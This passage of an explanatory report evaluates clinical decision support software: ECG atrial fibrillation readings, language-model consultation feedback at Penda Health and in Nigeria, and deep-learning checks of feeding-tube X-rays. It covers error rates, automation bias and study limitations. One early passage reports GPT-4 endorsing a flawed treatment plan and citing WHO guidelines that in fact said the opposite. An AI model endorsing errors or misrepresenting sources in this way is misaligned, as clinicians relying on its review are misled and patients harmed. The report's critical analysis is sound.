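Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, studied what happened when a computer wrongly read an ECG as atrial fibrillation. They retrieved 2,298 ECGs with that computer reading, from 1,085 patients, and had them reinterpreted. The reading was wrong on 442 ECGs (19%) from 382 patients (35%). The researchers then reviewed those patients' medical records. In 92 of the 382 (24%), the doctor who ordered the ECG had failed to correct the reading.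 Thirty-nine patients received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control heart rhythm, and 90 had unnecessary tests.

The 35% measures the software's errors, and the 24% measures how often doctors failed to correct them. When a doctor accepted a false reading, an unnecessary drug often followed. The 39 patients who received inappropriate treatment were 42% of those whose doctor let the reading stand. *Black Box Warning* cites 10%, which is their share of all patients with a false reading.

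In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) repeated the exercise in Swedish primary care and added flutter, a related rhythm that doctors also treat with anticoagulants. The software was wrong in only 89 of 988 patients (9%). The records contained the doctor's own interpretation in 77 of those cases, and in 36 of the 77 (47%) the doctor had accepted the error. Twelve patients started anticoagulants they did not need. None had a recorded major bleed, and five later received the correct diagnosis. In all nine cases where someone consulted a cardiologist, the cardiologist corrected the reading.

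The Swedish doctors accepted a larger share of the false readings, yet only about 4% of the patients whom the computer labelled as having one of these rhythms ended up with a false diagnosis, compared with 8% in the study by Bogun and colleagues. More accurate software may well have made the Swedish doctors less watchful, but they were also general practitioners rather than hospital doctors, and some of the tracings were hard to read. These two studies aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

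Both studies included only ECGs that the computer had read as atrial fibrillation, so neither counts patients whose atrial fibrillation the software missed. They also don't show how many of the doctors would have misread the tracing without the computer. Lindow and colleagues cite a randomised trial that made this comparison, in which internal medicine residents read ECGs with and without a computer interpretation. The computer reading raised their accuracy from 53% to 68% when it was right and lowered it from 57% to 48% when it was wrong. With a gain of 15 points and a loss of 9, computer readings would improve overall accuracy as long as they were right more than about 38% of the time, which real ECG software easily exceeds. Individual errors can still mislead many physicians. In another experiment that Lindow and colleagues describe, the computer misread the rhythm on two ECGs, and only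 24% of physicians corrected one error and 10% the other.

### Medication advice from language models

Early language models made medication errors that a non-specialist could easily miss. *Black Box Warning* describes a plan that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generated for a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection of the membranes around the brain. The plan contained two errors that an alert for excessive doses would not have caught. It recommended starting HIV drugs within two weeks, although a randomised trial had found that starting so early increased deaths. It also recommended drugs to lower the pressure inside the skull, when the patient would have needed fluid drained.

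The physicians then gave the plan to the newer GPT-4, which reviewed it favourably. When they asked for a reference on when to start the HIV drugs, it cited World Health Organization guidelines that actually recommend against starting early. It changed its answer only after they mentioned the trial. Developers have long since replaced both models, but a second model is still a weak check because it may have learned from the same texts as the first.

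More recent evidence comes from real consultations at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. In 2024, Penda introduced AI Consult, which used a language model to comment on clinicians' notes when they asked for feedback.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 consultations (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the clinicians' final notes. The 7.8% is an error rate for the model. The 67 recommendations show what clinicians recorded, but not exactly how many clinicians the tool misled. Some may have written the same thing before seeing its advice,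 in which case the tool falsely confirmed their decision rather than causing a harmful switch. The tool also helped in 118 consultations, where the final notes fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first version.

In the review, the model produced false statements in 50 consultations, most often by expanding an abbreviation wrongly or getting a drug name wrong. Its guidance matched local guidelines in all but 14 consultations, so it matched them in at least 101 of the 115 where the advice was harmful. Guidelines describe what suits most patients with a condition, and a recommendation that follows them can still be dangerous for a particular patient. A clinician who checked the advice only against the guidelines might therefore have missed the danger.

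Penda's own staff had earlier audited 100 cases and found no unsafe output. If the true rate was near 7.8%, 100 cases would almost never include zero unsafe outputs by chance. The scoring may explain some of the difference. The auditors gave each output one score from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding), so mostly useful feedback with one dangerous suggestion could still have scored well.

### Fewer treatment errors at Penda Health

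In January 2025, Penda replaced this version with one that ran automatically while the clinician typed. It used GPT-4o, then a current OpenAI model. A green tick meant no concerns, a yellow bell offered advice that the clinician could ignore, and a red pop-up required the clinician to acknowledge it before continuing. The clinician still made every decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not, across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda assigned the clinicians within each clinic in a way equivalent to randomisation. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, from March to mid-April 2025, clinicians with the tool made 12.7% fewer treatment errors (95% confidence interval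 6.8% to 18.3%) and 16% fewer diagnostic errors. They also prescribed wrong medications less often.

For treatment, the result works out at one fewer visit with an error in every 14. Together, the two figures imply that the error rate fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%. About half of the visits with the tool still contained a treatment error, broadly defined to include referrals, patient education and follow-up as well as drugs.

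A green tick was weak evidence that the treatment was right. The physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits whose last treatment check was green, compared with 68% of those whose last check was red. One patient received a drug unsuitable for the first three months of pregnancy, and the tool failed to suggest a safer one.

The benefit also depended on pressure from management. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower among clinicians with the tool, a difference compatible with no effect. Penda then began coaching clinicians and showing each one how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the group where the tool ran silently.

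Like an override rate, this measure counts alerts that clinicians were right to reject along with warnings they ignored. One clinician complained of red alerts for injections even when the notes showed that the patient was vomiting everything. If the injection was the right route, switching to tablets would have been harmful, but it could have improved the clinician's ranking. Treatment errors fell overall, so most of the changes were probably for the better.

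The study's error measurements also have limits. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained a treatment error (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The physicians judged written notes, which were longer when clinicians had the tool, so better documentation may account for some of the apparent improvement in care. When two OpenAI models rated the same kind of notes, the reductions in treatment errors were larger, at 19% and 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because a language model had already shaped the notes. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the physician raters and supplied several of the authors.

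Patients did not clearly benefit from the tool. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had it said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those whose clinician did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than four in ten patients answered the follow-up call. Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

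### Better plans without clearly better outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, then tested an almost identical tool in a randomised trial in Penda's clinics, this time without incentives for clinicians to use it. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

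Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% figure is the adjusted estimate; the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. Treatment failures are so rare in primary care that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients, according to one of the trial's authors.

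As in the earlier study, reviewers who read the notes preferred the treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. The trial also examined 1,000 outputs associated with red alerts. An expert panel judged 42 of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree and 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of these decisions unjustified, and at least 634 of those concerned advice it had rated safe and appropriate. With red alerts, clinicians therefore failed to act fully on good advice far more often than they could have followed bad advice.

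None of these results measures how often clinicians accept a wrong dose. The treatment ratings cover drug choice, referrals and much else as well as dose. The closest evidence is the trial's check of antibiotic prescriptions for patients with fever who needed antibiotics. Reviewers found poor-quality or unsafe prescriptions in 5 of 29 cases with the tool and 14 of 48 without it, too few cases to draw a conclusion. Goddard's experiment with planted prescribing errors is more direct, but it predates language models. A later trial planted errors in language-model advice about diagnoses, not prescribing.

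### Can clinicians filter the advice?

The raters of the Penda notes had to rely on what the clinician wrote down, so they could not know about a symptom the clinician had missed. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, avoided this problem at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined the same patient independently, treated the patient and later compared the health worker's two plans without knowing which came first. An error in the record system revealed the order of the plans for the early patients, so these comparisons used only the last 491.

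The health workers changed their prescribing in 54% of the notes and overwhelmingly found the feedback helpful. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes also preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. This makes the gains at Penda less certain, since reviewers there also worked only from notes. The Kano workers had different training and used a different tool, however, so their results can't show that the Penda gains weren't real.

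The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the health worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of all recommendations. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's, even though the researchers had trained them to treat the advice as potentially flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with.

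The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, because two competent doctors may prescribe differently. The health workers also knew that their plans would not determine anyone's treatment, which may have made them readier to accept a suggestion. Laboratory tests, a more objective check, gave mixed results. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer tests that would have come back negative for malaria, but more that would have come back negative for anaemia and urinary infections. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

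Some of the bad advice came from incomplete notes. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms the physician had recorded, its feedback improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

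## How software reads feeding-tube X-rays and which errors it makes

Software that checks a feeding-tube X-ray classifies one tube as safe or unsafe to feed through, a much narrower task than commenting on a whole consultation. Anyone who can read the X-ray can check the answer against it. Nearly all tubes are safe, so a program can be right almost every time and still pass some of the few that could kill a patient.

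### How a misplaced tube causes harm

A nurse or doctor passes the tube through a nostril and down the back of the throat, where the openings of the oesophagus (the gullet) and the windpipe are next to each other. An alert patient usually coughs if the tube enters the windpipe. Patients who are sedated or weak after a stroke, who often need tube feeding, may show no sign of this.

If staff then start the feed, a pump can push liquid into the lung for hours. The liquid fills the air spaces and inflames the tissue, which can lead to pneumonia, respiratory failure and death. The tube can also puncture the lung, letting air into the chest and collapsing the lung. A tube that stops in the oesophagus or coils on itself is usually less dangerous, but feed can flow back up to the throat and into the lungs.

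About 2% to 4% of feeding tubes enter a bronchus, one of the main airways of the lungs, according to *Pilot Evaluation of a Deep Learning Model for Nasogastric Tube Verification* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Estimates for all placement errors range from 1.3% to 89.5%, depending on what each study counted as an error, according to figures cited in *Deep Learning–Based Localization and Detection of Malpositioned Nasogastric Tubes* (Wang, Hwang and colleagues, 2024).

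### Acidity first, then an X-ray

Under UK guidance, the nurse first draws some fluid back up the tube with a syringe and tests it with indicator paper. A pH between 1 and 5.5 means the fluid is acidic enough to have come from the stomach, and feeding can start. If no fluid comes up, or its pH is above 5.5, the patient needs an X-ray.

The acidity test often fails to confirm a correctly placed tube, because many hospital patients take drugs that suppress stomach acid. More rarely, it passes a misplaced tube, for instance when the patient has inhaled stomach contents.

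Whoever reads the X-ray should answer four questions, usually called the four criteria:

1. Does the tube follow the path of the oesophagus and avoid the curves of the bronchi?
2. Does it run straight down across the carina, the point where the windpipe divides, without following either branch?
3. Does it cross the diaphragm in the midline?
4. Is the tip clearly visible below the left side of the diaphragm?

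Feeding is safe only if all four answers are yes. The lungs extend down behind the dome of the diaphragm, so a tube deep in the left lung can appear on a flat image to end below the diaphragm. A reader who looks only for the tip can miss this misplacement, but can detect it by answering the questions about the tube's path.

Staff take many feeding-tube X-rays at the bedside with a portable machine, and Wang and colleagues cite a study in which 16.9% of portable images were too poor to show where the tube was. Fluid in the lungs makes them look whiter, which hides the tube, and X-rays penetrate large patients less well.

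Doctors may also take a long time to check the X-ray. At the South Korean hospital that Park and colleagues studied, an average of 76 minutes passed between the X-ray and a physician's confirmation, and the wait exceeded two hours in 13 of 135 cases. Much of the software's appeal is that it can give an answer as soon as the image exists.

### How often the checks fail

NHS England, which oversees England's health service, classes misplaced feeding tubes as "Never Events", serious incidents that hospitals should largely be able to prevent by following national guidance. Its *Never Events* report for April 2021 to March 2022 lists 31 incidents in which staff fed a patient through a misplaced tube. In 14 of them, someone had misread an X-ray. Software researchers, including Wang and colleagues, cite these as UK figures, but they cover only England.

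The table adds later figures, including NHS England's final count for 2022–23 and its provisional count for 2025–26.

| Incidents from | Status | Misplaced tubes | Misread X-ray | Checks unclear or not described | Misleading acidity result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 to March 2022 | Final | 31 | 14 | 11 | 7 |
| April 2022 to March 2023 | Final | 32 | 18 | 7 | 7 |
| April 2023 to March 2024 | Provisional | 22 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
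| April 2025 to March 2026 | Provisional | 16 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| April to June 2026 | Provisional | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The causes for 2021–22 add up to 32, one more than the total of 31. NHS England's *Provisional publication of Never Events* (2022) listed 6 misleading acidity results for that year instead of 7, which would make the causes add up to 31.

The fall from 32 incidents to 16 may not mean that tube feeding has become safer. NHS England's *Provisional publication of Never Events* (2024) warns against comparing its totals with earlier periods because the list of events is changing. After 2022–23, the category's name also no longer specified that staff had given a feed. Provisional counts can rise or fall as hospitals finish their investigations, and the figures for April to June 2026 combine two reporting systems, while earlier figures came from one.

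Misread X-rays caused 47 of the 101 incidents in the four full years. The full name of this cause is "X-ray misinterpretation; no indication 'four criteria' used", which suggests that many readers skipped the criteria, though some may have used them without writing it down. The figures leave out every X-ray that staff read correctly, so they can't be used to calculate how often the criteria fail when applied. They also don't record whether anyone used software.

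### Classifying the image or tracing the tube

One design, the whole-image classifier, learns from X-rays that physicians have labelled as showing a safe or a misplaced tube. Training adjusts the program's internal settings until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Given a new X-ray, the program calculates a number between 0 and 1 and compares it with a threshold to classify the tube as "safe" or "unsafe".

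A clinician who sees only a classifier's answer can't tell whether the program found the tube. The program built by Wang and colleagues shrinks chest X-rays to 512 pixels across, which leaves a 3 mm feeding tube only three or four pixels wide. A classifier might also learn to rely on something else that tends to appear with misplaced tubes in its training images, such as other equipment on the patient.

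The other design traces the tube before classifying its position. One network marks every pixel it identifies as tube. A second network uses this tracing and the original X-ray to classify the position as safe or unsafe. The software that Park and colleagues tested works this way. The program by Wang and colleagues also outlines the lungs and diaphragm, so the second network can compare the tip's position with these landmarks. Clinicians can see the tracing laid over the X-ray and check whether it follows the real tube.

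Researchers usually grade a tracing by its Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of pixels the tracing shares with an expert's outline, divided by the total number of pixels in both. A perfect match scores 1. Both programs score about 0.65, but a low score is hard to interpret for such a thin object. If the tube is four pixels wide and the whole tracing lies one pixel too far to the left, it scores 0.75, though it would look fine to a doctor. A tracing that follows the tube exactly for half its length and then stops, missing the tip, scores 0.67.

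The distance between the traced tip and the real one is more informative, and it averaged 1.6 cm and 2.8 cm in the two hospital test sets that Wang and colleagues used. The tip should lie about 10 cm below the point where the oesophagus joins the stomach, so an error of that size makes little difference for a well-placed tube but could matter for one that has barely reached the stomach.

### Accuracy figures before 2025

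Earlier results mainly show that developers had little evidence about misplaced tubes. Wang and colleagues describe a whole-image classifier, published by Singh and colleagues in 2019, that was trained on 5,475 X-rays to recognise tubes in a bronchus. In a test on 100 images, it detected 88% of the tubes in a bronchus (sensitivity) and correctly ruled out that misplacement in 76% of the other images (specificity).

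Wang and colleagues' own program detected every misplaced tube in both hospital test sets, but one set contained only one misplaced tube and the other contained six. They give the 95% confidence interval for the program's sensitivity as 100% to 100%. They calculated it by repeatedly drawing random samples from the test results, which contained no misses, so no sample could contain one. An exact 95% interval for six out of six starts at 54%.

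The program did worse on a public collection of X-rays with 267 abnormally placed tubes. Its sensitivity there was 74%, which would mean it missed about 70 of them. Some tubes in the collection were a longer type that runs past the stomach into the intestine, which may explain part of the drop.

Tubes in the lung, the most dangerous kind, were especially scarce, with 12 in the training images and only one in the two hospital test sets combined. The physicians who labelled the training images often disagreed about which tubes were in the lung (kappa 0.27), so a thoracic radiologist made the final decision.

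### The Kangwon hospital evaluation

Park and colleagues published a more recent test in December 2025, using 135 consecutive portable X-rays from Kangwon National University Hospital in South Korea, taken between March and September of that year. A radiologist and a lung specialist each judged whether it was safe to feed through the tube, and they agreed in every case. The software counted a tube as safe only if its score was above 0.90, a strict threshold the researchers chose to reduce the risk of classifying a misplaced tube as safe.

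| | Physicians: safe | Physicians: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Software: safe | 123 | 1 |
| Software: unsafe | 5 | 6 |

Park and colleagues report a sensitivity of 96.1% and a specificity of 85.7%. They count a safe tube as a positive result, so sensitivity is the share of safe tubes that the software passed (123 of 128), and specificity is the share of unsafe tubes that it caught (6 of 7).

Park and colleagues give the number of unsafe tubes as 6 in the abstract but 7 in the text and the results table. Seven must be right, because no whole number out of 6 comes to 85.7%. The abstract also gives the upper end of the confidence interval for the 85.7% as 97.7%, while the text gives 99.7%. An exact calculation gives 99.6%, so the 97.7% is probably a typing error.

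The unsafe tube that the software passed had coiled on itself. Its tip appeared below the junction of the oesophagus and stomach, where a safe tube's tip would be. Feeding through it could have caused a fatal pneumonia. The software traced the tube largely correctly but misclassified it. Park and colleagues think that the classifier relied on how low the tip lay and had been trained on too few coiled tubes to treat a loop as a danger. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the result. In effect, the software applied only the last of the four criteria. Someone who followed the tube from the top of the image would have had a good chance of noticing the coil.

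The strict threshold did not prevent this error because the coiled tube scored above 0.90. A design that withheld uncertain answers would not have prevented it either, unless its cut-off was even higher.

For the five safe tubes that the software flagged, the tracing stopped partway down, probably because the spine or another dense structure overlapped with the tube. A flag like this would mean another look at the image or a delayed feed. A clinician could also see the error, since the drawn line would end in the middle of the chest while the tube continued. The tracing of the coiled tube had no such visible fault, so the clinician would have had to notice the tube's shape and decide that the label was wrong.

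Conditions at Kangwon favoured the software. The hospital had supplied some of the 1,799 X-rays used to train it, so the test does not show how well it would work with another hospital's machines and patients. Three of the nine authors list an affiliation with Ziovision, the company whose website hosts the prototype. The two physicians who set the standard also read the X-rays with the software's help so that the researchers could time them. Park and colleagues describe the physicians' judgments as blinded but do not say whether the physicians made them separately from the timed readings. If the physicians could see the software's output while setting the standard, they may have agreed with it more often than they would have without it.

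Park and colleagues also combine different dangers in their count of seven unsafe tubes, which includes any tube that is unsafe to feed through, whether it is in the lung or coiled. They give no separate detection rate for tubes in the lung.

### What the same rates would mean for 1,000 tubes

Suppose a hospital uses the software on 1,000 tubes, 30 of them misplaced, and the software performs exactly as it did at Kangwon. It would pass about 4 of the misplaced tubes (1 in 7) and flag about 38 of the other 970 (5 in 128).

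| | Software: safe | Software: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly placed | 932 | 38 | 970 |
| Misplaced | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 936 | 64 | 1,000 |

About 4 misplaced tubes would be labelled "safe", and about 38 correctly placed ones would get a warning. Only 40% of warnings would be correct. About 1 in 220 tubes labelled "safe" would be misplaced, compared with 1 in 33 of all tubes. A doctor who checked five tubes a week would see a misplaced tube labelled "safe" about once a year, which is rare enough to encourage complacency.

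The predictive value would be lower if the hospital followed the UK sequence. Suppose the acidity test correctly clears 500 of the 970 well-placed tubes and none of the misplaced ones. Only 500 patients then need an X-ray, and 30 of them have a misplaced tube. The software still labels about 4 of those 30 "safe", but it gives only about 456 "safe" labels overall, so roughly 1 in 106 is wrong. The software is as accurate as before, but the acidity test has removed many of the well-placed tubes that it would have correctly labelled "safe".

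Overall accuracy barely reflects these misses, because safe tubes are so common that the software's handling of them largely determines the score. In the example with 1,000 X-rays, the software's accuracy is about 95.8%. A program that labelled every tube "safe" would reach 97% while passing all 30 misplaced tubes. At Kangwon, the software was right in 129 of 135 cases, and a program that always answered "safe" would have been right in 128.

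Measures of agreement between software and physicians can mislead in the same way. Park and colleagues report a Gwet's AC1 of 0.96 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.64 from the same 135 X-rays. Both statistics adjust for agreement by chance, but they estimate chance differently, and kappa drops sharply when nearly all cases belong to one group. Neither measures how many unsafe tubes the software passed as safe. Park and colleagues also average the detection rates for safe and unsafe tubes to get a "balanced accuracy" of about 91%. Unsafe tubes get half the weight in this average, but there were only seven of them.

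The estimate of 4 missed tubes is therefore very rough. The same calculation would give no misses if the software had caught the coiled tube at Kangwon, and about 9 if it had missed one more unsafe tube. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 42.2% to 99.7%, so the software could miss anywhere from none to 17 of the 30. Even if it had caught all seven unsafe tubes, its true detection rate could have been as low as 59%. The estimate of 38 false warnings is firmer because it comes from 128 safe tubes, though its interval still runs from about 11 to 76.

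Researchers would need about 190 misplaced tubes to measure a detection rate near 86% to within five percentage points. At Kangwon's rate of 7 in 135, that would take more than 3,600 consecutive X-rays. If only a small share of misplaced tubes are in the lung, measuring how well the software detects those would take several times as many.

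## What clinicians decide when software says a tube is safe

A "safe" label on a misplaced tube harms the patient only if a clinician accepts it. Some clinicians would have judged the same tube safe without software, so we first need to know how well they read these X-rays alone.

### Finding the tip and deciding to feed

In *Accuracy of interpretation of nasogastric tube position on chest radiographs* (2025), Creeden, McFadden and colleagues tested 68 radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, at two conferences. None had a postgraduate qualification in interpreting chest X-rays. Each read the same 15 images without software. The tube ended in the stomach in six images, the oesophagus in six and the lung in three. The radiographers marked where they thought the tip was, then said whether it was safe to feed.

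| | Right decision on feeding | Wrong decision on feeding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the tip correctly | 778 | 115 | 893 |
| Marked the tip wrongly | 91 | 36 | 127 |
| Total | 869 | 151 | 1,020 |

About three-quarters of the wrong decisions came from radiographers who had found the tube's tip, so software that only traced the tube to its tip would not have given them new information. Most radiographers who marked the wrong spot had followed the tube but stopped short of a faint tip, and they usually still made the right decision.

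The radiographers judged feeding safe in 61 of 408 readings (15%) where the tube was in the oesophagus and in 7 of 204 (3%) where it was in the lung. In all seven lung errors, they had marked the tip correctly but still called the tube safe. They could not ask a colleague, and the researchers had given them no criteria for a safe position. Training probably makes a large difference. Creeden and colleagues cite a hospital audit in which specially trained radiographers were right in 98.5% of 4,449 examinations, although those images may have been easier.

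Trainee radiologists mostly made the opposite error, calling a safe tube unsafe. In *Are radiology residents safe to report feeding nasogastric (NG) tubes* (Chew, McGuire and colleagues, 2026), 28 trainees each judged 20 X-rays and made 50 errors in 560 readings. Of those errors, 46 were of this kind, which could delay a feed or lead to a needless reinsertion. In the other four, trainees called a tube safe when it ended where the oesophagus meets the stomach. Nobody called a tube in the lung safe, but only two of the X-rays showed one. Only 15% of the doctors invited took part, and they may have been the more confident ones.

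Ten of the 28 got all 20 images right. That is a strict standard, since someone who reads 95% of images correctly would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. Chew and colleagues had earlier given the same 20 images to 249 medical students. The share with a perfect score rose from 7.6% to 58.2% after an online course with 30 practice X-rays. Any benefit from software therefore depends on whether the clinicians being compared have had this kind of training.

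### Five junior doctors in Glasgow

Drozdov, Dixon and colleagues (2023), in *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, tested software with the kind of clinicians meant to use it. Five junior emergency doctors in Glasgow looked at 335 X-rays and chose "feed" or "do not feed" for each. A month later they judged the same X-rays in a new order. This time they also saw the software's estimates, shown as percentages above each X-ray, of how likely the tube was to be correctly placed, misplaced outside the airways, or in a bronchus. The researchers asked them to weigh these estimates against their own judgment. The researchers treated the consensus of three radiologists as the correct answer.

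With the software, the doctors' average agreement with the radiologists rose from a kappa of 0.53 to 0.65. The P value was .05, which just missed significance because the researchers had required a value below .05. Drozdov and colleagues also report that accuracy rose from 69% to 78%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the kappas, which on this mix of images imply an accuracy of roughly 77% without the software and 83% with it. Creeden and colleagues cite 79% for the same doctors, apparently without software. The 69% and 78% may be predictive values rather than accuracies.

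The most reassuring result is that the doctors never passed any of the 25 tubes in a bronchus as safe when they used the software. Without it, they did so in 5 of 125 readings.

The software was often wrong about the other tubes. It detected 73% of the unsafe tubes and correctly cleared 83% of the safe ones, so it passed nearly 40 unsafe tubes and flagged just over 30 safe ones. Because five doctors read every image, doctors saw a misleading result about 350 times. The article does not report what they decided in those cases. Some of the misleading percentages were probably close to 50%, which would have made them easier to dismiss than a plain "safe".

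The doctors also agreed more with one another when they had the software (0.77, up from 0.65). Agreement would rise whether the software led them to the right answer or to the same wrong one.

In a separate test, the software labelled 47 of 121 misplaced tubes as correctly placed, and all 47 needed to go only 1 to 3 cm further in. This suggests that tubes stopping slightly short would be the most dangerous. The radiographers in the study by Creeden and colleagues also had most trouble with tubes that stopped in the oesophagus. If clinicians and software tend to err on the same images, many wrong "safe" results will confirm a clinician's own mistake.

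Bering, which makes the software, paid the salaries of three of the twelve authors and has since received approval to market a version in the UK. Tubes were misplaced in 41% of the test images, far more than a hospital would see. Doctors who expect a misplaced tube in two images out of five are likely to look more carefully than doctors who expect one in thirty.

### A larger experiment with breathing tubes

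The most closely related larger experiment used X-rays of breathing tubes instead of feeding tubes. A breathing tube goes through the mouth into the windpipe, and its tip should lie 3 to 7 cm above the carina, where the windpipe divides. In Novak (2025), 18 clinicians from six specialties classified 400 X-rays as showing a tube that was too high, too low or well placed. One image turned out to contain no breathing tube and was left out of the analysis. Four weeks later, they classified the images again with software that outlined the tube, marked the carina and displayed the distance between the carina and the tip.

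Clinicians' accuracy rose from 73.6% without the software to 77.4% with it. For critically misplaced tubes (less than 2 cm or more than 8 cm above the carina), it rose from 79.3% to 89.0%. Most of this gain came from tubes that were much too high, where accuracy rose from 52.0% to 77.5%. Clinicians took about 36 seconds per image with or without the software, so it did not lead them to hurry.

This software gave a measurement and left the clinician to interpret it. A feeding-tube program that displays "safe" provides the interpretation too, so clinicians might rely on it more. Judging whether a feeding tube is safe also requires checking its whole path, which a single distance cannot describe.

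In both experiments, every clinician read the images first without software and then with it. Some of the improvement could therefore come from practice, familiarity with the viewing program or remembering difficult images. Novak found no sign that accuracy rose as the clinicians worked through the images, which is evidence against a large practice effect. But that result doesn't rule out other differences between the sessions, such as how hard people tried. If half the clinicians had started with the software, these effects would largely have cancelled out.

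Even with a better order, an average could not show how often the software misled someone. In Novak's experiment, the clinicians gave about 270 more right answers with the software, out of nearly 7,200, which raised accuracy by 3.8 points. They could have done this by correcting 270 errors and making no harmful switches, or by correcting 1,270 errors and switching from right to wrong 1,000 times.

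The Glasgow averages fit an equally wide range of behaviour by doctors. Suppose the doctors were right 77% of the time alone, the software was right 79% of the time and their errors were independent. By the formula for a clinician's accuracy with software, the rise to 83% could come from doctors who accepted a third of the software's valid corrections and none of its wrong ones, or from doctors who accepted 70% of the valid corrections and about 40% of the wrong ones. The second group would put patients at far greater risk if the software got worse, for example after the hospital bought a new X-ray machine.

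One of Novak's results does suggest that software can make clinicians more confident in a wrong answer. With the software, clinicians were slightly more likely to report high confidence or certainty when they wrongly classified a well-placed tube as misplaced. The article doesn't report whether the software caused these errors, which lead to needless tube adjustments.

### What hospital staff want from the software

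For *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (2024), Thieme, Rajamohan and colleagues asked eight doctors, four nurses and three reporting radiographers at a London hospital how software might help with feeding-tube X-rays. Most worked in intensive care. They were responding to proposals, not a working product, so their answers show how they expected themselves and their colleagues to act, which may differ from what they would do.

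The first difficulty was deciding who should see the software's output. The researchers had assumed it would be radiologists, but intensive-care doctors usually checked the X-ray themselves because the official report could take more than a week. Radiographers, who take the X-ray, see it first and often spot a misplaced tube at once, but hospital rules did not let them authorise feeding. One doctor imagined that, if software took over the assessment, nurses would read its answer and start the feed, but nurses could not open the X-ray to check that answer.

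Staff preferred doctors to judge the X-ray before seeing the software's answer, partly so that junior doctors would still learn to read the images. This order would also leave a record of any change of mind. But it would save the doctor no time, and several staff doubted that the software would be much use to someone who still had to look at every image.

The clinicians disagreed most about what form the software's answer should take. One radiographer wanted only a yes or no on whether feeding was safe, because an explanation would require him to examine the X-ray himself. A stroke doctor wanted the software to flag abnormal tubes and never to call one safe. This would avoid false "safe" labels, but clinicians may come to read the absence of a flag as an all-clear, as with prescribing alerts.

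Staff thought a drawing of the tube over the X-ray would be nice to have but rarely essential, since most tubes are easy to see. It would help most with crowded or blurred images and unusual anatomy. The software may also be least reliable on those images, and a junior doctor may be least able to tell when it is wrong.

The clinicians worried more about software that filled in the safety form. At this hospital, doctors must answer a fixed set of questions about the tube's path before anyone may start the feed. Two junior doctors said automatic answers could make them "lazy", and one suggested the software should fill in the form only after the doctor had opened the X-ray. Others feared juniors would not dare to overrule the software.

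Doctors take shortcuts even without software. An audit by one of the junior doctors found that only 83% of the forms were complete. He also recalled a senior colleague who saw a tip that seemed to be below the diaphragm and missed that the tube had gone through the lung. A doctor who usually checks only the tip would struggle to catch a software error like the one with the coiled tube at Kangwon.

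### Reading an X-ray in about a second

Park and colleagues report that, with the software's help, the radiologist at Kangwon averaged 1.21 seconds per X-ray and the lung specialist 1.33 seconds. The two doctors may have only glanced at the label, since nobody could work through four written questions in that time.

The figures don't support that conclusion. Park and colleagues didn't report reading times without the software, so the two specialists may have been just as fast on their own. They had 8 and 12 years of clinical experience, and an experienced reader may be able to follow an ordinary tube's path at a glance. Novak's clinicians needed 36 seconds, but they also had to measure a distance and rate their confidence. Both Kangwon specialists caught the coiled tube, though perhaps not during the timed readings.

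Park and colleagues describe these as pure interpretation times under controlled conditions and do not claim that the software sped up care. On the ward, nearly all of the wait for a doctor's confirmation came before anyone looked at the image, so software that cut a few seconds from the reading would not noticeably shorten it. The software would save much time only if staff started the feed without waiting for a doctor, which would remove the check on the software's errors.

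### What a direct test would need

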